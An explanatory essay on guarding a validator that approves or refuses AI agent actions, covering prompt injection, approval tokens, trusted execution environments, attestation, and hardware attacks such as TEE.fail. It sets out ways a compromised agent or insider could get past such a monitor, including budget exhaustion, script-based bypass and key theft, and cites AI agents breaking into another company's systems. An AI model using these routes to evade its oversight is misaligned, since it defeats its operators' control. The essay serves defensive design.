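# Protecting the validator of AI agent actions with trusted execution environments and threshold schemes

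## What is an independent validator of agent actions, and how can it be compromised?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that acts through tools. It can pay invoices, delete files or reconfigure servers, often without a person watching each step. An independent validator is a separate program that allows or refuses each action the agent proposes before it is carried out. This is similar to an office rule that one employee prepares a bank transfer and another releases it.

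The case for a separate program is that language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. The user's instructions, a web page and a supplier's invoice all reach the model as one stream of text, and anyone who controls part of that stream can plant their own instruction in it (prompt injection). The planted text may override a spending rule in the agent's prompt, because the prompt is part of the same stream. A validator outside the agent applies the rule to the proposed payment itself, regardless of why the agent proposed it.

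### The path of an action

A company might let a payments agent spend up to $10,000 a day. The agent needs to settle an invoice for $2,400. It has no bank password, so it can only send the validator a proposal that specifies the amount, the account and the invoice. The validator finds that the agent has already spent $7,000 that day, adds the new amount to get $9,400, and issues an approval, a signed statement that this one exact payment may go ahead. The approval goes to a third component, the executor, which holds the bank credentials. The executor checks the signature and pays. If the invoice had been for $3,100, the total would have reached $10,100, the validator would have refused, and the executor would have had no approval to act on.

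Computer scientists call a checkpoint like this a reference monitor. The idea grew out of work such as Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which needed people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson described the threat as a single hostile user who modifies the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements, which Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) apply to AI agents in *KAIROS*: it must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for somebody to validate.

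The "always invoked" requirement is hard to meet. A validator that checks the agent's declared tools will receive every call to the payment tool, but if the agent can also write and run a script, the script's network requests bypass the validator. Hempel and colleagues therefore put their monitor at the edge of the virtual machine in which the agent runs, where tool calls and script requests arrive as the same kind of network operation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to divert agents from ordinary tasks, the whole system cut the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

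The demand for smallness pulls against the wish for a clever validator. A language model can weigh context that a fixed rule misses, but nobody can validate its decisions in general, and since it has to read text that an attacker may have written, prompt injection works on it too. Hempel and colleagues let a model rule only on the actions that their written policy leaves open, and they keep it out of the part of the system on which confinement depends. As for "tamper-proof", their paper gets there by assumption: the host and the monitor are trusted and correct. (The host is the machine on which the validator runs, with its operating system, its hypervisor, which is the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, and whoever administers them.)

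### What an approval has to contain

The approval carries a hash of the exact action so that the agent can't use it for a different payment. A hash is a short fingerprint, computed here from the amount, the account and every other field, and it changes if any of them changes. The executor computes the hash of the payment it receives and compares it with the one in the approval. In *ZeroGate* (2026), a signed pass permits one write to a storage system, and a write with a different hash needs a new pass even if it is smaller than the approved one.

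However, the same payment can be described in several ways. An account number with spaces and the same number without them are different texts that identify the same account. *CAVA* (2026) states as a proposition that if a decision binds only to the raw text of an action, different text with the same effect may evade a policy keyed to the original text. A company that blocks an account number written one way would then pay the same account if the number were written another way. The remedy is to translate every proposal into a single canonical form with fixed fields and hash that form.

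Three more fields deal with time. The policy version records which rules the validator applied, so if the company lowers the limit to $5,000 at noon, the executor can reject approvals from the morning. A one-time number, or nonce, stops anyone from using the same $2,400 approval twice, because the executor keeps a list of the nonces it has already accepted. The expiry time limits how long a stolen or forgotten approval stays dangerous and how long the executor has to keep old nonces.

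*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a signed decision record that also names the executor entitled to use it, so the record cannot be replayed against a different one. The record may set tighter limits than the agent requested, which the executor must enforce. The tokens in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) include a sequence number from a budget ledger and a hash of the facts behind the decision. A token is no longer valid if those facts have changed by the time the executor receives it.

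To enforce a daily limit, a validator needs to add each approved payment to the running total before it checks the next proposal. Suppose the limit is $10,000, nothing has gone out yet today, and two $6,000 proposals arrive together. If the validator reads the running total for both before it adds either, both pass and $12,000 leaves the account. The proof about forbidden combinations of actions in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also holds only if the checkpoint admits actions one at a time.

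According to *ZeroGate*, a valid signature identifies who issued an approval, which matching hashes do not, but it does not prove that the decision was sound. A validator with a bad policy, or with somebody else's policy, still produces valid signatures.

### Why only the executor holds the credentials

None of these fields matters if the agent can reach the bank some other way. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proves a small theorem about this. (Its planner, gateway and effector are the agent, validator and executor here.) The theorem assumes that lasting changes can be made only with the executor's credentials, that the executor must report each change to a recorder and wait for a sealed acknowledgment before making it, and that nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key. Under these assumptions, every lasting change has a log entry that was sealed before the change took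 effect. This follows because the change has to pass through the executor, the executor cannot proceed without the acknowledgment, and nobody can forge the acknowledgment. If the agent can read a copy of the bank password in a configuration file, the first assumption is false and the conclusion no longer follows.

Their main result puts a ceiling on the chance that an attacker produces a record which passes every check although one of the guarantees has failed:

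negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term is the probability of breaking the signatures or the hashes, which is negligible if the key length λ is adequate. The other terms cover deployment failures. They are the probabilities that a change is missing from the log (ε_tc), that a step depended on an undeclared input (ε_dep), and that the recorder's clock fails to move steadily forward (ε_clock). A leaked executor password counts towards ε_tc.

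The sum accounts for forged signatures but has no term for theft of the validator's signing key. Rhodes and Kang openly assume that the signing root is uncompromised, which is reasonable for a proof, and they leave validators made up of several parties to future work. They also note that an action can pass every check even if the contract itself was a bad idea.

The extra machinery adds little delay, at least at small scale. On a single machine, Rhodes and Kang's prototype raised the time for one simple action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds. Their security test is less informative. They injected 10,000 actions that skipped the validator and 10,000 tampered logs, and the check over the finished record rejected them all. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms that the mechanism works but does not establish a security property, since the checks reject such records by construction.

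### Parallax, a worked case

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes and tests a complete system of this kind. The agent runs in its own process, which cannot access files or call tools. It can communicate only with its language model and, through one channel, with a second process called the engine. The engine contains both the validator and the executors. Every proposal crosses the channel and goes through up to four tiers of checks.

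- Written rules allow or deny an action by its type and target, in under a millisecond.
- Two classifiers run side by side, one a set of 37 patterns for dangerous commands and the other a small language model trained to recognise prompt injection. Either can block.
- A separate large language model judges unclear cases, up to 100 a day by default. It receives only the type and content of the action and nothing of the agent's conversation, and it must repeat a secret string in its answer, as a sign that the content has not hijacked it.
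- A human decides what remains. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, the answer is no.

All four tiers fail closed, meaning they refuse an action whenever they cannot complete a check. If the trained classifier is missing from the disk when the engine starts, however, the system logs one warning and continues with the patterns alone. Anyone who can delete that file can therefore weaken the second tier without causing a refusal.

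In Fokou's early runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused to propose any of the harmful actions, so the validator had none to check. For the evaluation, Fokou therefore removed the agent's model and used a test program to feed 280 harmful actions directly into the checks, as a fully compromised agent might, along with 50 legitimate ones.

| Setting | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
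|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The settings differ only in whether the trained classifier checks seven types of action, including writing files and sending email. By default it skips them because it raises too many false alarms on them. The classifier was trained on examples of injected text, and it labeled ordinary email bodies and files as attacks with full confidence. These errors account for 14 of the 18 false positives. When the classifier skips these actions, the large language model has to judge them without context, and it misjudged all three attacks that got through: a file deletion, a web request to a plausible address, and a command that lists the machine's environment variables.

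These results are good, but there are reasons to discount them. The first version of the policy did worse. Testing showed that its rules left out credential files, the system's password file and the validator's own directory, and Fokou closed those gaps and added 17 command patterns before recording the results above. He reports this openly and calls it a normal part of the life of a security policy, which it is. But the 98.9% therefore measures performance on attacks that had already shaped the policy, and new attacks might well succeed more often. The false-alarm rate of zero is also uncertain. Even if the 50 legitimate actions were a random sample of real work, a validator with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6% would raise no alarms in about one such test in twenty.

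Twenty-six of the 280 attacks targeted the validator itself, for instance by trying to read or change its policy files, and Parallax blocked all of them. But all 26 reached the validator as proposed actions, which are its normal input. The test did not cover attackers who run code directly on the host, modify the engine program or compromise the pipeline that delivers it, because the threat model excludes them. Fokou lists the "single trust anchor" as a limitation, since "the entire security model fails" if the engine is compromised.

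And the engine is a fairly large thing to trust. Besides the validator it holds the code for shell commands and browser automation, a memory system and a web server, all in one process, so a flaw in the web server is a flaw next door to the validator's rules. That sits badly with the old demand for smallness. (The reference implementation of Muruaga, which does authorization and little else, runs to about 2,500 lines.)

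Other threat models have limits similar to Parallax's. Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot reach the decision point, the enforcement gateway or the key management, and Hempel and colleagues and Rhodes and Kang make similar assumptions. This is reasonable in a study of misbehaving agents, but a company about to let software spend its money would be relying on one process on one machine for every decision, and an attacker has every reason to target that process first.

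### Five routes to compromise

An attacker who wants to get past the $10,000 limit can alter the validator's code or policy, steal its signing key, feed it false inputs, bypass it, or shut it down.

An attacker may be able to alter the policy with a single edit. If they change the limit in the validator's configuration from 10,000 to 10,000,000, the validator still issues genuine approvals, with the right key, a fresh one-time number and a valid expiry. The policy version in the approval helps only if the executor can independently tell which version to accept. Altering the code does the same damage and is harder to spot, because the configuration file still shows the right limit.

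An attacker who has the signing key can bypass the validator. They can sign approvals on a laptop, and the executor cannot distinguish these from real ones. The attacker can also exceed the daily limit unless the executor keeps its own running total, because the validator's total doesn't include spending approved this way. The validator's log shows nothing wrong because the forged approvals never pass through it.

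False inputs can compromise the validator even when its code and key are intact. The validator allowed the $2,400 payment because it found $7,000 in the day's record. If that figure comes from the agent, the agent can report zero. If it comes from a file on the host, whoever controls the host can replace the file with yesterday's copy. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) offers a partial solution in which the validator accepts only facts signed by independent sources, each with an expiry and an identifier that ties it to the current request. In its software deployment example, the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner must each sign a statement about a release before an agent can deploy it. Similarly, a payments validator could request a signed balance from the bank. It would then rely on the bank's key and records, which is usually safer than relying on the agent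 or the host, but its inputs could still be false if either the key or the records were compromised.

A request bypasses the validator if it reaches the bank without an approval, which can happen when a password leaks or the executor's signature check has a bug. Scripts allow a subtler bypass. Parallax inspects the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so a compromised agent could write a harmful program to disk in one innocuous-looking action and run it in another. Fokou names this as a limitation and proposes tracking which files the agent wrote.

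An attacker who shuts down the validator should not be able to steal anything. An offline validator can't reject payments, so the executor must fail closed, blocking all payments until valid approvals resume. Fokou accepts this disruption deliberately, on the principle that the worst failure should be a blocked legitimate action. But if suppliers complain and someone switches on an emergency bypass, the outage has given the attacker a way around the validator. Fokou warns that constant false alarms also push users to disable the safety layer.

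### Who the attackers are

The agent starts with the least power to compromise the validator. It can choose what to propose and when, supply misleading inputs, search for stray credentials and flood the validator with requests. In Parallax, for example, it could use up the day's 100 model judgments before submitting the action it is trying to get approved. If it can run code on the host, it gains most of an administrator's powers. This is a live concern because in July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found.

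A host administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can ordinarily read the validator's memory, including the signing key. They can also replace the policy, restore old records or stop the process. On rented machines, the cloud operator has similar powers through the hypervisor, which runs beneath the operating system and is hidden from the company's own administrators. Someone with physical access, such as a data centre technician, can bypass the software by attaching equipment to the machine.

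The last attacker is the software supplier, who doesn't need access to the running system. Whoever writes the validator, a library inside it or the underlying operating system can build in a flaw before delivery. Anderson warned in 1972 that a programmer might leave a trap door in an application, or in the software beneath it, that a particular string of input characters would later open. In a payments validator, that string could be an invoice reference submitted by the agent.

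Two techniques aim to protect the validator against some of these people. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program's memory from the host. It can also prove to a remote party which program the processor has loaded, a procedure called remote attestation. A threshold scheme divides the validator's authority among n parties, for example by giving each a share of the signing key, so that any t of them, but no fewer, can approve an action.

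## How does a trusted execution environment protect the validator?

Cloud machines typically have no hardware mechanism that isolates all of a customer's data, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* in Communications of the ACM. A TEE adds that isolation, so protecting the validator's secrets no longer depends on trusting the software beneath it.

In principle, a TEE blocks two of the five routes to compromise: altering the validator's code or policy, and stealing its key. It protects much less against the other three. The host still carries every message to and from the validator, so it can withhold or replace inputs, and it can stop the validator at any time. The TEE also does nothing about requests that bypass the validator.

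### How the processor keeps the host out

The processor encrypts the validator's memory with a key that the host's software never receives, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. However, AMD notes that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so a host can at least see when a value repeats at that address.

AMD needed three versions of Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) to close the more obvious gaps. The original SEV encrypted memory but left the processor's registers exposed. Registers are small stores that hold the numbers in current use, and they may hold parts of the key while the validator signs an approval. The hypervisor could read or change them whenever it interrupted the virtual machine. SEV-ES encrypts the registers as well. SEV-SNP, which Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates to AMD's server processors of 2021, also protects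 the integrity of memory.

Integrity matters because a host can tamper with memory that it cannot read. Suppose the validator keeps the day's running total in memory. In the morning, when the total is zero, the host saves an encrypted copy of that memory page. By the afternoon the total is $9,400. If the host could restore the morning's copy, the validator would decrypt it and allow another $10,000. SEV-SNP prevents this. According to enclaive, a confidential-computing company, a virtual machine that reads a private page gets either the last value written there or an exception. This protection covers only memory, so the host could still roll back a total saved on disk.

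Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), puts a software module between the host and the virtual machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes a "TDX module" that runs in its own processor mode and reserved range of memory, and manages the separation between host and virtual machine. The hypervisor can still start and schedule the virtual machine, but only through the module.

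### Whom the company still has to trust

Intel also makes an older kind of TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolates part of a single program in a region called an enclave. Slides from Intel compare who can access confidential data under each arrangement. On an ordinary machine, access extends from the application to the cloud provider's administrators. TDX blocks the provider's administrators, the firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, but not the operating system inside the virtual machine or its administrators. SGX also blocks that operating system and its administrators.

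A confidential virtual machine protects the validator from the cloud provider, but an employee who can log in to it can still read the key. The company can prevent this by building an image with no remote login. SGX avoids the problem and fits the old requirement that a reference monitor be small, but a developer has to separate the sensitive part of the program from the rest. An existing validator can usually move into a confidential virtual machine with few changes, but the trusted code then includes a whole operating system.

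Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a third arrangement, Nitro Enclaves. The customer splits a small, isolated virtual machine off from an ordinary one, called the parent instance. The customer's own administrators on the parent instance cannot read the enclave's memory. However, AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that the Nitro Hypervisor, which is AWS's software, both isolates the enclave and issues its attestations. A Nitro enclave can therefore protect the validator from an intruder in the company's cloud account, but a company that suspects AWS itself would have to rely on AWS's own assurance that the enclave is secure.

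Confidential computing on graphics processors (GPUs) matters only if the validator includes a language model large enough to need a GPU. NVIDIA's version encrypts data passing between the GPU and a confidential virtual machine, and between GPUs.

| Technology | What it isolates | Whom the company still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Intel, and the code in the enclave |
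| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel, including its TDX module, and everything and everyone inside the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD, including its firmware, and everything and everyone inside the virtual machine |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own | AWS, and the code in the enclave |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | Work on the GPU, joined to a confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA, in addition to the processor's maker |

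All of these also depend on the hardware working as its maker intends. In a white paper on TDX, Intel claims protection from "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks", and TDX does not stop every attack of either kind.

### Attestation, step by step

Isolation protects the wrong program just as well as the right one. A host administrator could start a validator with a limit of $10,000,000 inside a genuine TEE, and the processor would keep everybody out of that one too. The executor therefore needs proof of which program is running before it accepts the program's signatures. For the payments validator, the procedure could run like this:

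1. The company builds the validator's code, its libraries and its policy, including the $10,000 limit, into one image. The build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same bytes.
2. The build tool computes the expected measurement, a hash of the image, and the company gives it to the executor.
3. The host loads the image into a TEE. The TEE measures what it has loaded, and the host cannot change the result.
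4. The validator, now running, generates a pair of signing keys in protected memory. The private key never leaves.
5. The executor sends the validator a nonce. The validator passes the nonce and a hash of its public key to the TEE, which puts both in a document beside the measurement and signs the whole with its attestation key.
6. The executor checks the document.
7. If every check passes, the executor registers the public key as belonging to a validator with that measurement.
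8. The validator approves the $2,400 payment by signing with its private key, and the executor checks the signature against the registered public key.

Without the public key in step 5, the document would prove only that a genuine validator is running somewhere, and an attacker could present it alongside their own key.

The reproducible build in step 1 matters mostly to outsiders. An auditor who has read the source code can build it, compute the hash and compare it with the attested one. If two builds of the same source give different hashes, the auditor can't check that the running program was built from the code they read, and has to trust the company that it was.

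*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for anyone who relies on an attestation. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, which rules out ordinary software imitating a TEE. The measurement must match the expected one. The nonce must be fresh; otherwise, the host could replay an old attestation for a key that has since leaked.

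The executor should also check the firmware version, because manufacturers fix some security flaws with firmware updates, and a machine without the update still produces valid signatures. An SEV-SNP report and a TDX quote (Intel's name for the report) both include the platform's version, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* and *Intel TDX*, two short guides from Automata, a company that maintains attestation software. The executor can reject any platform whose version is older than the latest important fix.

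AWS Nitro Enclaves report measurements as numbered values called PCRs. PCR0 covers the whole image, PCR1 the kernel and PCR2 the application. An enclave started in debug mode reports zeros for all of them. If a developer tests with a debug enclave and leaves the zeros in the executor's list of accepted measurements, the executor will accept any debug enclave, whatever program it runs.

A measurement covers only what is in the image. If the validator reads its limit from a file on the host after launch, an attacker can edit the file and the attestation will still verify. If the policy is inside the image, the same edit changes the measurement and the executor refuses the new key. Parallax's classifier file belongs in the image for the same reason. Every policy change then produces a new measurement, which the company has to distribute to the executor. This is inconvenient but arguably useful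 for a spending limit, because nobody can raise the limit unnoticed.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published a common architecture for remote attestation in 2023 (RFC 9334) and a format for attestation claims in 2025 (RFC 9711). *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines the architecture with records of what an agent has done.

"Attestation" can also refer to something weaker. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes SPIRE, a widely used system that gives programs short-lived certificates. Before SPIRE issues one, a background process on the same host checks properties of the program such as its user account and the hash of its container image. This stops one program from getting another's certificate. But an administrator who controls the host can presumably feed the background process false information, so a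 company that wants protection from its own host needs to check who signs the attestation.

### Releasing a key only to attested code

A key generated inside the TEE disappears when the validator restarts, so the executor has to register a new one. If many executors rely on the same validator, the company may prefer a key that survives restarts. It can get one from a key service that releases secrets only to a program with the right measurement.

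AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) works this way with Nitro Enclaves. The host stores the validator's signing key in encrypted form, and only KMS can decrypt it. When the enclave starts, it generates a temporary key pair and sends KMS the encrypted signing key with an attestation document that contains the temporary public key. KMS compares the measurement in the document with the one in its access policy. Under the policy in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, KMS refuses a request with the wrong PCR0 or no valid attestation. If the measurement matches, KMS decrypts the signing key and encrypts it again under the temporary public key. According to AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves*, the host relays this reply but cannot read it, because only the private key inside the enclave can decrypt it.

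The same method could protect the executor, which needs it at least as much. An attacker who controls the executor's host can take the bank password and pay themselves without forging an approval. If the executor also runs in an enclave, KMS can release the password only to the attested executor.

This moves trust from the people who run the server to the people who run the key service, and the permissions are easy to get wrong. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for security mistakes, rates any enclave key with a permission that lacks the attestation condition as high severity, because an intruder on the parent instance could then use the key directly. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* warns that if the key also accepts permissions from the account's general access system, any administrator of that system can write a rule that bypasses even a correct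 condition. The company should therefore ensure that whoever administers the validator's server cannot edit those permissions.

Each new version of the validator has a new PCR0, so somebody has to edit the access policy at every release. AWS also lets the policy check PCR8, which identifies the certificate that signed the image. New versions signed with the same certificate then work without an edit, but so does any other program signed with it, so whoever holds the certificate's private key can replace the validator. For a program that guards money, I would use PCR0 despite the extra edits.

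### Proof-of-Guardrail, which attests every answer

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built and measured a system of this kind in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They considered a different attacker, a developer who offers an AI agent as an online service and falsely claims to run a guardrail, which is a filter that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. Users cannot inspect the developer's server, and the developer does not want to publish the agent.

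In this design, an open-source program containing the guardrail starts in a Nitro enclave, and AWS's hypervisor measures it. The program then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement does not cover. The agent can reach a language model only through a relay inside the enclave, and the relay applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. On request, the enclave produces an attestation that contains a hash of the answer. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the one in the attestation.

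Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram, running GPT-5.1. They simulated three kinds of tampering. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the attestation invalidated its signature in all 100 trials, and changing the answer produced the wrong hash in all 100. Jin and colleagues present these as checks that the implementation works. A hash is supposed to change when its input does, and none of the trials attacked the enclave or the program running in it.

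The measurements of delay are more informative:

| Task | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check, ToxicChat examples | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's answer, ToxicChat examples | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check, FacTool-KBQA examples | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's answer, FacTool-KBQA examples | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

The paper reports an average overhead of 34%, which matches the mean of the two ToxicChat rows, while all four rows average about 30%. Neither figure is precise because response times varied widely. The time for an answer, for example, was 2,828 ± 1,663 ms. Producing an attestation took another 98 ms, and verifying it took 5 ms.

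The enclave ran on a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw. Jin and colleagues explain that the enclave needs a larger machine because everything in it has to fit in memory. The larger machine still costs only about $140 a month, and the added cost would be far lower for a company that already runs its validator on a machine of that size.

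A payments validator should depart from this design by keeping the agent out of its enclave. In this design, the agent shares the enclave with the guardrail, so an agent that manages to run commands there could bypass the guardrail while the measurement stayed correct. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to prompts that cannot execute, but keeping it out of the enclave is simpler.

### Attesting the signing key once

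Proof-of-Guardrail produces a new attestation for each answer that needs one, whereas the payments validator in the eight steps attests its signing key once and then signs approvals without further attestation. Producing and verifying an attestation takes about 103 ms, which hardly matters for a bank transfer but totals about 17 minutes when an agent makes 10,000 small file changes one after another.

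Attesting every action has three advantages. A stolen signing key is useless on its own, because each approval also needs a new signature from the TEE. An auditor can check an old approval without knowing which keys the executor had registered at the time. Each attestation also includes the current version of the platform, which may change after registration if the cloud provider moves the virtual machine to another computer. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) proposes small changes to AMD's design so that third parties can detect a move to a vulnerable platform.

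Attestation does not tell the executor whether the validator is still behaving properly. The measurement describes the program at launch, so if an attacker later exploits a bug and takes control of the running validator, the next attestation will contain the same measurement. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that remote attestation has traditionally concerned the state of the platform, and proposes attesting an agent's observed behavior as well. Both kinds of attestation fail if an attacker extracts the TEE's attestation key, because the attacker can then forge the attestation documents.

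A sensible compromise is to register each signing key for an hour and then replace it with a new key and a new attestation. That takes 24 attestations a day, or about two and a half seconds in total, and a thief who copies a key can use it for an hour at most. The executor could still require a separate attestation for an unusually large payment.

### When the validator is a language model

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the models that made the judgments ran outside the enclave. The safety check used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content, through an outside service called OpenRouter, and the fact checker also relied on outside services. The attestation could therefore show which service the program in the enclave called and that the program followed the reply, but not which model produced the reply or whether somebody had altered it before the service returned it. Jin and colleagues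 leave users to decide whether to trust the outside service.

The same gap would appear in Parallax. Its written rules and classifiers could run in an ordinary CPU enclave, but its large language model would probably need a GPU. For the attestation to cover that model, the company has to run it on a confidential GPU and measure everything that shapes its verdict: the weights, the software that runs them, the prompt and the settings. The weights may take up tens of gigabytes, but the image does not have to include them if the measured program contains their hash and rejects any weights that do not match.

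If the validator uses a GPU, the executor has two documents to check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate NVIDIA report for the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the attestation checks succeed.

Bicakci's design addresses much the same problem in grant applications by linking each verdict to the model, the scoring rules, the prompt and a hash of the application. He notes that this does not certify that the decision is good. Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without requiring trust in a hardware maker, but Bicakci considers them to need too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

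Confidential GPUs are practical by comparison, although measurements of how much they slow inference differ widely. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a machine with one H100 GPU from Google Cloud and ran two models with and without confidential mode. In confidential mode, requests took 21% longer with Mistral-7B and 27% longer with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Total output fell by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the ordinary machine. The paper reports drops of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential figure. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity. Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, was off during their tests, and they say they make no claim about whether the security setup was complete.

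On the newer B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reduced performance by only 1 to 3% with well-chosen settings, but by 30 to 40% with standard software. Most of that gap is time spent waiting. Each command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45, and producing a single token (a word or part of one) can take well over a hundred commands. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when 181 commands were sent one by one, but only 4% longer when they were bundled into one. Standard software also leaves the GPU idle while it copies each token back to the main processor, which a patch fixes.

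The low figures may not apply to a validator, which reads a long proposal and returns a short verdict. When Asad and Grunseid spread a model over eight GPUs, the loss was about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens but 14% for answers of 256. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they read the input, and reading makes up a larger share of the work when the answer is short. A verdict of "allow" or "refuse" is shorter than any answer they tested. However, a patched 72-billion-parameter model on a single GPU showed almost no loss even with 256-token answers, because it had no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. A company that wants a confidential language model as its validator should therefore choose one that fits on one GPU.

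Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so independent tests of their best settings would be welcome. They did not measure how long attestation or virtual machine startup takes. They also assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead.

The slowdown will hardly matter for many validators. At Parallax's default of 100 model judgments a day, even a 40% slowdown would go unnoticed. The expense of renting a confidential GPU that sits idle most of the day would matter more.

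## Which attacks break the hardware protection?

In autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to the memory of fully updated Intel servers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the key needed to forge attestations. Other attacks require only control of the host's software, and firmware updates have blocked most but not all of them.

### Why the memory encryption leaks

A TEE encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and on current server processors, writing the same value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls this determinism a major root cause of the recent physical attacks.

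Suppose the validator keeps its latest verdict at a fixed address, with 1 for "allow" and 0 for "refuse". An attacker who taps the wires between the processor and the memory sees one of two ciphertexts there but can't decrypt either. If a payment leaves the bank whenever one of them appears, the attacker learns that this ciphertext means "allow" and can read the verdicts from then on.

Signing keys can leak in a similar way. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, each signature uses a fresh secret number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

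s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Here z is the hash of the message, d is the signing key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and compute the key:

d = (s·k − z)·r⁻¹ mod n

To compute r, the software works through k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a table of precomputed values. The table is public, so an observer who can match ciphertexts to its entries learns which entry the program selected, and therefore those bits of k. The long-standing practice of writing signing code whose running time does not depend on the key does not prevent this, because the leak comes from the values rather than the timing.

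Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by mixing in a value that changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel dropped this on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. That is a reasonable choice for a company that wants to put whole virtual machines in a TEE, but a small validator that would fit in 512 megabytes gets the weaker encryption too.

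### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer only lets the attacker watch the traffic, while an active one changes it.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
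| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Interposer | Passive | Active | Passive |
| Targets | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | SGX attestation key | Reading and writing of protected SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

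WireTap was the first of two attacks from Georgia Tech and Purdue. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers built an interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted the key that SGX's attestation depends on.

Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that two of them lead to the same physical location, and the attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. According to its makers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory". Replay would let the host restore the morning's running total, which SEV-SNP's integrity protection is supposed to prevent. The same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, also created duplicate addresses, and KU Leuven notes that Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. But Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses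 only later, so a startup check misses it.

TEE.fail extended the passive approach to DDR5, the memory used in the newest servers. Chuang and colleagues tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 machines. On Intel, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on one key per machine, the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies. The team recovered this key from a machine whose Intel attestation status was "UpToDate". On AMD, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The AMD processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop an attacker who reads the memory bus directly.

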